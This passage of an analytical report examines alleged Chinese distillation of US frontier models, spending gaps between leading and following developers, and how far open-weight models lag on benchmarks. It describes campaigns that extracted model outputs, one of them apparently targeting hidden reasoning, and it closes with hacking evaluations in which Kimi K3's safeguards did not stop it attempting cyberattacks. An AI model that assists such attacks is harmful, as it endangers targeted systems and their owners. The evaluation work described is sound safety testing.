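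Anthropic later reported a much larger case, in which operators linked to Alibaba held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The finding is cited in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, a Washington think tank. SCSP gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for the four companies, and cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

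The table compares these volumes with three training sets that researchers have used openly, using sizes from The RLHF Book. For the campaigns, it assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Lambert suggested and Epoch AI used for MiniMax.

| Training set or campaign | Examples or exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million |
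| DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models (2025) | 800,000 | 4 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| DeepSeek from Claude | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI from Claude | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax from Claude | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba from Claude | 28.8 million | 290 billion |

The figures in the campaign rows could easily be wrong by a factor of several, since an exchange may be a short question or one step in a long programming task. Still, three of the four companies seem to have collected more text than any of the public training sets contains. Lambert thought the amount MiniMax took could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek collected much less, under half of what it had generated from its own R1 for the smaller models. If Anthropic saw most of the traffic, DeepSeek can't have depended much on Claude in this period, although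 it may also have used other companies' models.

Anthropic claims that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost, and that the Chinese companies' progress depends on it "in significant part". The exchange counts don't establish this, and they don't show how much of the text the companies kept or what their models would have scored without it. Anthropic also argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. The Qwen results support this argument only indirectly. Training on a teacher's answers takes very little compute, but a large student must first be pre-trained, which takes a lot.

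On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a stronger claim in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also consider DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training costs misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

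That last criticism is reasonable, and it applies to any estimate of training compute that ignores where the data came from. But the agencies offer no measurement to support the word "core", and some of their details are hard to reconcile. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't have contributed to the original R1, which was released in January 2025. The agencies' list for Moonshot even includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

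OpenAI's accusation followed on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it stopped the operation, the number of users had reached 15,000. The operation targeted OpenAI's hidden reasoning. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no evidence and declined to share more, citing security.

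This campaign could hardly have helped Moonshot build Kimi K3, its strongest model, which it had announced in mid-July, before the activity peaked. The prompts could have helped with a later model. The two busiest days produced only a fiftieth as many examples as DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment, though each example may have been more valuable because it exposed reasoning that customers can't normally see.

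The accused companies have said little in public about the substance of the distillation allegations. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply. SCSP records that Alibaba denied an allegation, but the allegation was a separate one about chip supply. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the Chinese government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue of distillation to unite Congress and the executive branch behind a common agenda.

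Some doubts came from outside China's government and universities. After American officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for K3, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some praised the model's technical innovations. About two months before OpenAI made its own accusation, its president, Greg Brockman, wouldn't confirm that Moonshot had distilled K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

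### Whether distillation drives the best Chinese models

Few people dispute that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but there is disagreement about how much this helps them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from another Washington think tank, presents the practice as one of several ways around China's growing shortage of computing power. If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, a leader could lengthen its lead considerably by stopping it. Lambert and several other writers on AI think stopping it would have a modest effect.

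Their main reason is the shift to reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that a few years ago a developer could get close to the frontier by training on enough of a leader's answers. Now those answers mainly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and the follower still has to build the tasks, check the results and pay for the compute. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that a leader's text gives a model an excellent start in reasoning, but thinks that Chinese developers would not slow down much without it.

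Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues instead that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a leader's model can grade the follower's attempts. Anthropic did see DeepSeek use Claude for grading. Lambert objects that this would be far too slow and expensive for a full training run, which may involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Even if DeepSeek had used each of its 150,000 exchanges with Claude to grade an attempt, it would have graded less than 1% of that total. But it could have used Claude's judgements to train a cheaper grader of its own, so Thompson's argument might still hold in a weaker form.

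Kimi K3 is the best-documented case, and both sides can cite it. It scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but did much worse in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* treats this unevenness as a possible sign of distillation, which would fit the experiments in which narrow tests overstated the student models' abilities. The unevenness could also mean that Moonshot put less work into those two areas. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model's performance but is far from a full explanation. He points out that K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and performs in practice roughly as expected for its size. He adds that Moonshot would have used Claude's outputs even if they helped only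 a little.

The timing of China's progress doesn't fit the agencies' account well either. According to SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 at the earliest, so most of the narrowing came before them, and the gap widened while they were under way. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and without distillation the gap might have widened further. SCSP warns that the index can't separate China's own engineering from what it gained by distillation.

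Some developers say they have trained strong models without using a rival's outputs. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling any other company's model, and the model scored 97% on the 2025 AIME. But Microsoft has plenty of chips, so it is a poor example of a follower. Z.AI may be a better one. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, mentions Anthropic's warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos for security reasons, so Z.AI could hardly have distilled it on a large scale, though it may have distilled other Claude models.

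A developer could settle much of this by training the same base model twice, once with a leader's outputs and once with text from an older open model, and then putting both through the same reinforcement learning. Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand doubt that anyone will publish such a comparison for a leading closed model, because the developer would have to reveal how it got the outputs. They argue more informally that if distillation were enough to produce a model like K3, anyone could now catch up by training on K3's own outputs, and nobody has.

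The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects that if the leaders managed to cut followers off, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent developers most. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. Xu has also suggested that leaders might gain from letting some distillation continue, because companies that rely on it may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

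## What following costs: evidence from company spending

Distillation lowers a follower's costs, but the follower still has to pay for pre-training, experiments and staff. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October. With these documents and some outside estimates, we can compare what leaders and followers spend, and ask whether a leader earns back its money before rivals match its models.

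### Why the second developer pays less

A leader tries many ideas before it commits to a large training run, and most fail or turn out not to matter at scale. A follower already knows that the result is possible, so it can put all its effort into achieving it. It can often learn from papers, rumours or newly hired researchers which approach worked.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. If a rival could skip everything except the final runs, it would need a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, which would cancel a tenfold compute lead.

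Some followers have come close to a leader's result within months. In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design, but DeepMind published the details only on the day RoseTTAFold came out. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on proteins from an international prediction contest, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and took roughly half as much compute to train. The outline was enough for the team to come close, but the missing details probably mattered, since Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 used its compute more efficiently overall.

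Other developers imitated OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months of its announcement in September 2024, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks, though this is hearsay. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would put rivals further behind than the dates suggest. Anthropic also had plenty of compute, so its speed is little evidence of what a follower with less compute could do.

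### The tenfold gap

Epoch AI compiled 2025 spending figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.AI. The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents and cover only part of the year. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections in December 2025.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic (full year) | MiniMax (nine months) | Z.AI (six months) |
|---|---|---|---|
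| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

If MiniMax and Z.AI kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, their compute cost about $620 million together. Anthropic spent eleven times that total, or about 18 times as much as Z.AI and about 28 times as much as MiniMax. OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

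The spending gap is smaller for R&D compute than for compute as a whole, because Anthropic had many more customers to serve. It spent about 40% of its compute budget on inference, compared with 21% for MiniMax and 5% for Z.AI. Anthropic spent a little over seven times as much on R&D compute as the other two combined.

A follower must also increase its compute spending quickly to keep the same ratio to the leader's. Anthropic's compute spending has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In April, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the overall gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much so far. It saw reasons to expect the gap to widen soon, since American companies were building enormous data centers while export controls and weak domestic chip production held Chinese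 companies back.

### Followers still pay for experiments

If copying removed the need for research, followers would spend most of their R&D compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu checked this by comparing MiniMax's and Z.AI's published spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later.

Final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.AI and 22.6% at MiniMax. For each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI's total R&D compute spending was therefore about 1.3 times Z.AI's and 2.4 times MiniMax's. Perfect copying would save far more, a factor of about ten, because the follower would pay only for the final run.

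MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, and Anthropic has accused it of a large distillation campaign. But much of the difference comes from Hailuo, MiniMax's family of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.AI's, though this is a lower bound because the research behind Hailuo stays in the total. Denain and Wu call the evidence that catching up is cheaper inconclusive, which seems right given only three companies and wide error bars. Their figures are also in dollars, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

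The comparison also leaves out savings within the final run. A follower may train a smaller model, or train its model with less compute, because the leader has shown which design to use. DeepSeek is the best-known example.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek based this figure on about 2.8 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

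DeepSeek hasn't published its total research spending. If final training runs made up the same share of its R&D compute as at the three companies above, developing V3 would have taken between $25 million and $58 million of compute. That range is only an illustration, but it suggests how much the widely quoted $5.6 million for V3's final training run could understate the cost of developing the model. The $5.6 million is comparable with the $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs for several models in 2024, not with its $5 billion for all R&D compute.

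Comparing operations instead of dollars avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. If the guess is right, DeepSeek followed OpenAI with a tenth of the training compute.

R1 was at first slightly weaker than o1. For the SemiAnalysis report *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran both generations of models on a set of tests from that period. The first R1 scored 12 points below OpenAI's preview version of o1, on a scale where the period's best model gets 100. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview came out. If the update added little compute, a tenfold saving in that time is about 26-fold a year. This is well above Ho's best guess of tenfold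 for catch-up progress, but Epoch AI points out that learning to build reasoning models improved training efficiency far more than most other innovations have. DeepSeek's success is therefore a poor guide to how quickly developers catch up in an ordinary year.

### Who gains more from efficiency

In April 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of whether savings like these let a developer with a tenth of the compute compete at the frontier. It argues that a saving closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. It applies this test to three things a follower can do: invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, and use the leader's models.

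Developers with little compute do invent good methods. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong incentive to look for such savings. A failed experiment also costs less on a small training run than on a huge one, so a follower can afford to try stranger ideas.

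But testing ideas takes compute, and some methods prove useful only at a scale that followers can't reach. The leaders also pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Epoch AI says a roughly twofold difference remains after adjusting for local prices. It adds that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, though it concedes that these inventions may not have required much compute. Still, nothing here suggests that followers invent faster than leaders, as they would have to.

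Leaders and followers copy each other. Leaders read the academic literature and can study open-weight models in full, while a follower has to guess at the details of a closed one. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others leave universities for the big laboratories. Epoch AI also cites an economic study of other industries, in which a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value only roughly indicates AI capability, but an effect of that size doesn't seem large enough to replace 90% of a company's compute.

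That leaves distillation, which helps followers more than leaders at the frontier and may reduce the compute they need several-fold. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute "probably can't fully make up" for the gap, but it doesn't rule out that they could, especially after another breakthrough like reasoning.

Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, and skipping failed experiments cuts it by another factor of 1.3 to 2.4, as the spending shares of Z.AI and MiniMax suggest. Together, these would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about five to ten. This estimate is generous to the follower, because the two savings probably overlap and the leader also learns from others. But a follower near the top of that range would have nearly closed a tenfold compute gap, at least for matching what the leader has already released.

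### The case that followers need less

Cloutier and colleagues present the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with Epoch AI's position. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each starting when a leader introduced a new kind of ability, and find that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in less than five months. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose.

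They still use Fable for their own daily work because, they write, its surrounding software is better and public benchmarks are easy to tune for. Their study also covers only three eras, a small sample for a trend, and measures how long followers took to match the first strong model of each era. By then, the leader had usually released something better. Their results therefore show that followers reproduce breakthroughs quickly, which Epoch AI accepts, but are weaker evidence that a follower can stay level with the leader.

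A different objection is that a dollar may buy more in China. In the July episode of his podcast, Lambert said he was starting to think that Chinese developers turn money into good models more efficiently than American ones. The cause might be lower pay, subsidies or training that suits the work, but he didn't claim to know which. He imagined a future model that costs Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot $4 billion. If that ratio held generally, a tenfold gap in spending would be only a fourfold gap in what the money buys. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the lag would shrink from twelve months to about seven.

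Lambert also mentioned a Moonshot engineer's explanation that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. On this account, the lower cost comes from following, so a company would lose it on reaching the frontier. Other advantages he and his co-host Brand discussed could last longer. They described Chinese research teams of 200 to 300 people who concentrate on a single model and have few customers to distract them. The spending figures support the point about customers, since serving them took a much smaller share of compute spending at MiniMax and Z.AI than at Anthropic. Brand thought Chinese developers might also buy the same training data as the leaders, later and at a discount.

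Chinese developers may also have more chips than outsiders assume. Lambert believed that their use of chips in Malaysia and other places beyond the reach of export controls had grown massively within six to nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists an analysis of 2024 and 2025 trade records that is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. These chips probably don't change the figures for MiniMax and Z.AI, which published their compute bills. But the tenfold gap is based on those two companies, and Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba may have had much more compute.

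On balance, Epoch AI's verdict holds up as a claim about overtaking the leader, because none of this evidence shows a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute taking the lead and keeping it. It would be too pessimistic if applied to matching the leader's earlier results, and a leader's income may depend on how long others take to match them.

### Whether leaders earn their money back

The clearest estimate for a single generation of models comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which covers OpenAI's finances while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. It estimates that revenue in those four months was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. In the four months before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had spent about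 $5 billion on research and development.

OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover that $5 billion at a gross profit of $500 million a month. It had four months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three and OpenAI released a successor. Selling GPT-5 for longer would not have helped much, because if the price of a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls almost sevenfold in ten months.

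The result depends on which research counts towards GPT-5, and Sevilla and colleagues call their choice illustrative. Some of that research will also benefit later models. But OpenAI's accounts for the whole of 2025 support the same conclusion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron that show revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion.

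Followers were even further from covering their costs. In the periods Epoch AI covers, Anthropic spent a little over $2 for each dollar of revenue, MiniMax about $6 and Z.AI nearly $12. Followers spend less in total, but they also sell much less.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's operating margins, adjusted to exclude pay in shares and some donations. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue and margin, and Josh You gives compute spending for that quarter.

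| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 19% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 | 11% |

A leader can therefore cover its current costs, including research, at least on this adjusted measure. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests around April, at the start of a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. This did Anthropic little visible harm, presumably because customers had moved from Opus 4.5, which was already months old, to newer models.

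Competition from other leaders seems to have hurt more than competition from followers. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak then. Strong open-weight models came out in the same months and may have taken some business too. GPT-5 likewise soon lost its lead to Google, rather than to a follower with little compute.

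Demand for open-weight models is growing. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They describe investors' fear that models will become interchangeable, with thin profit margins. But followers don't always undercut the leaders. One of the hosts of Lambert's podcast paid $200 a month for the largest K3 plan and described its price as similar to those of rival plans. He found that K3 wrote simpler code than OpenAI's models but missed unusual cases that they caught. The hosts expected abilities just behind the frontier to become cheap and widely available, while the best models remained scarce. In that case, a leader's profit would depend on how much customers will pay for the last few months of progress.

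Anthropic has bet heavily that customers will pay a lot. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't need the capacity. The payments are due over several years, and the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments to put toward them. At the third quarter's rate, meeting those commitments would take all of its revenue for six and a half years.

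## Observed time gaps between leading and following models

A leader can charge extra for its newest model only until rivals match it. Estimates of how far followers trail range from about six weeks to 14 months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how analysts measure the gap.

### How to count the months

Analysts usually measure the lag by taking a follower's new model and finding when a leader first released one as good. But exact matches are rare, because leaders release models weeks or months apart. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). When K2.6 came out in April, GPT-5 was 8.4 months old and Gemini 3 Pro was 5 months old, so an analyst could reasonably report a lag anywhere from 5 to 8.4 months.

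Epoch AI can count a follower as level with an earlier leader even if the follower's score is lower, because each score has a margin of error. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the follower must come out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this rule, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026. If the follower had needed the higher score, the average would have been six months.

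The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to publish its weights on 4 November. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted from the day the weights came out and found that the model was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. Counting from the launch gives 52 days. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so Raschka put the current lag at 93 days. The current lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, so its average over all days is longer than the lags on release days.

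An analyst can also estimate how long followers will take to match the leader's latest model. This forward-looking gap matters more to a leader planning its investments, but nobody can measure it until a follower has caught up. In July, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, was about five months behind on the ECI. But if the trend for Chinese models continued, none would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Using separate trends for Moonshot and Z.AI reduced the estimate to a little under nine months.

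That forecast may prove too long. Less than seven months after the Mythos announcement, K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index Raschka used, and scaling01 considered Fable 5 nearly as capable as Mythos Preview. But the forecast was about the ECI, and Chinese models tend to look better on Artificial Analysis's indices.

### The published series

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 ECI points. Its estimate for January to May 2026 is four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI also reports that the leading models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, which is closer to the stricter six-month estimate than to the four-month one.

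Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This average is more than twice the figure for open-weight models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that Epoch AI used a different rule for the country comparison, treating models as equal if they scored within one point of each other. Another is that American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, count as followers in the open-weight comparison but not in the country comparison. They mattered most in the early years, when China was furthest behind. No Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release.

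Chinese models also took a long time to pass OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. None had done so by December. In Epoch AI's May scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released more than nine months after o3, is one point ahead of it.

Epoch AI's more recent estimates cover narrower skills. Its *Open-weight models* page lists a September 2026 estimate of a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. An October estimate put the lag in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, at six to seven months. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in cyber capabilities.

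The general gap between open-weight and closed models may have widened since May. *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and reported in November that its successor, Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That 8-point increase equals the average gap in May.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The clearest evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who reported that catch-up time had halved. Open-weight models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after about 17 months if the halving holds for that era. They then took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2.

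The trend depends heavily on whether DeepSeek-R1 had already caught up when it came out in January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues counted the gap as closed only with the updated version in May. Raschka counted the original R1 as a match for the leading models of 130 days (4.3 months) earlier. If Raschka is right, open-weight models caught up slightly faster in the reasoning era than they have since, and the gap has not halved.

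*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found that the time gap between closed and open models was smallest around R1's release and had grown since. The team used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, it set a threshold every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. This method leaves out thresholds that no open model has crossed yet, but it does so at every date, so the present can be fairly compared with the past.

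Other evidence suggests that the gap narrowed, at least in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argued that K3 had cut the general gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

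Raschka's figures for individual releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and K3.1 Pro 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. The lag was clearly longer in 2023 than it is now, but the evidence that it has kept shrinking since early 2025 is weak.

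### How the choice of test changes the answer

Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of four. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of about three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

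Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June and placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had come out two months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found a gap of 3.4 months.

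| Model | Tests | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests in five fields | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests in four fields | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack on a network | just under 7 | AISI |
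| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.5 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

The Intelligence Index gives short lags partly because 58% of its weight, by scaling01's count, comes from tests of agents and short coding problems, skills that Chinese developers have concentrated on. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the broader ECI.

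Easy tests can also hide a gap. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Another advantage of PortBench is that developers can't train on it. The WeirdML team found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This is the best evidence that tuning to benchmarks, or leaked test questions, makes followers look closer than they are. The team suspected that the gap was even larger on real work, since developers also train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain.

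The private results could instead overstate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private benchmark, which may have made closed models look better. But CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup, and still found an eight-month lag.

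Practical experience also suggests a wider gap, though less clearly. Cloutier and colleagues, for example, prefer Fable 5 to K3, even though K3 scores higher. But they also report that users preferred Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2, which had outscored it, so the higher-scoring model isn't always the more useful one, even among the leaders.

### Kimi K3's hacking skills

K3's weakest results came from a joint test by AISI and CAISI in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The test used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for every stage it completes. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The institutes didn't name those models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,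 study shows*). K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes also ran K3 through a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two best American models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

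The institutes call these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers can't switch off those safeguards, while K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The practical difference for someone who wants to misuse a public model is therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

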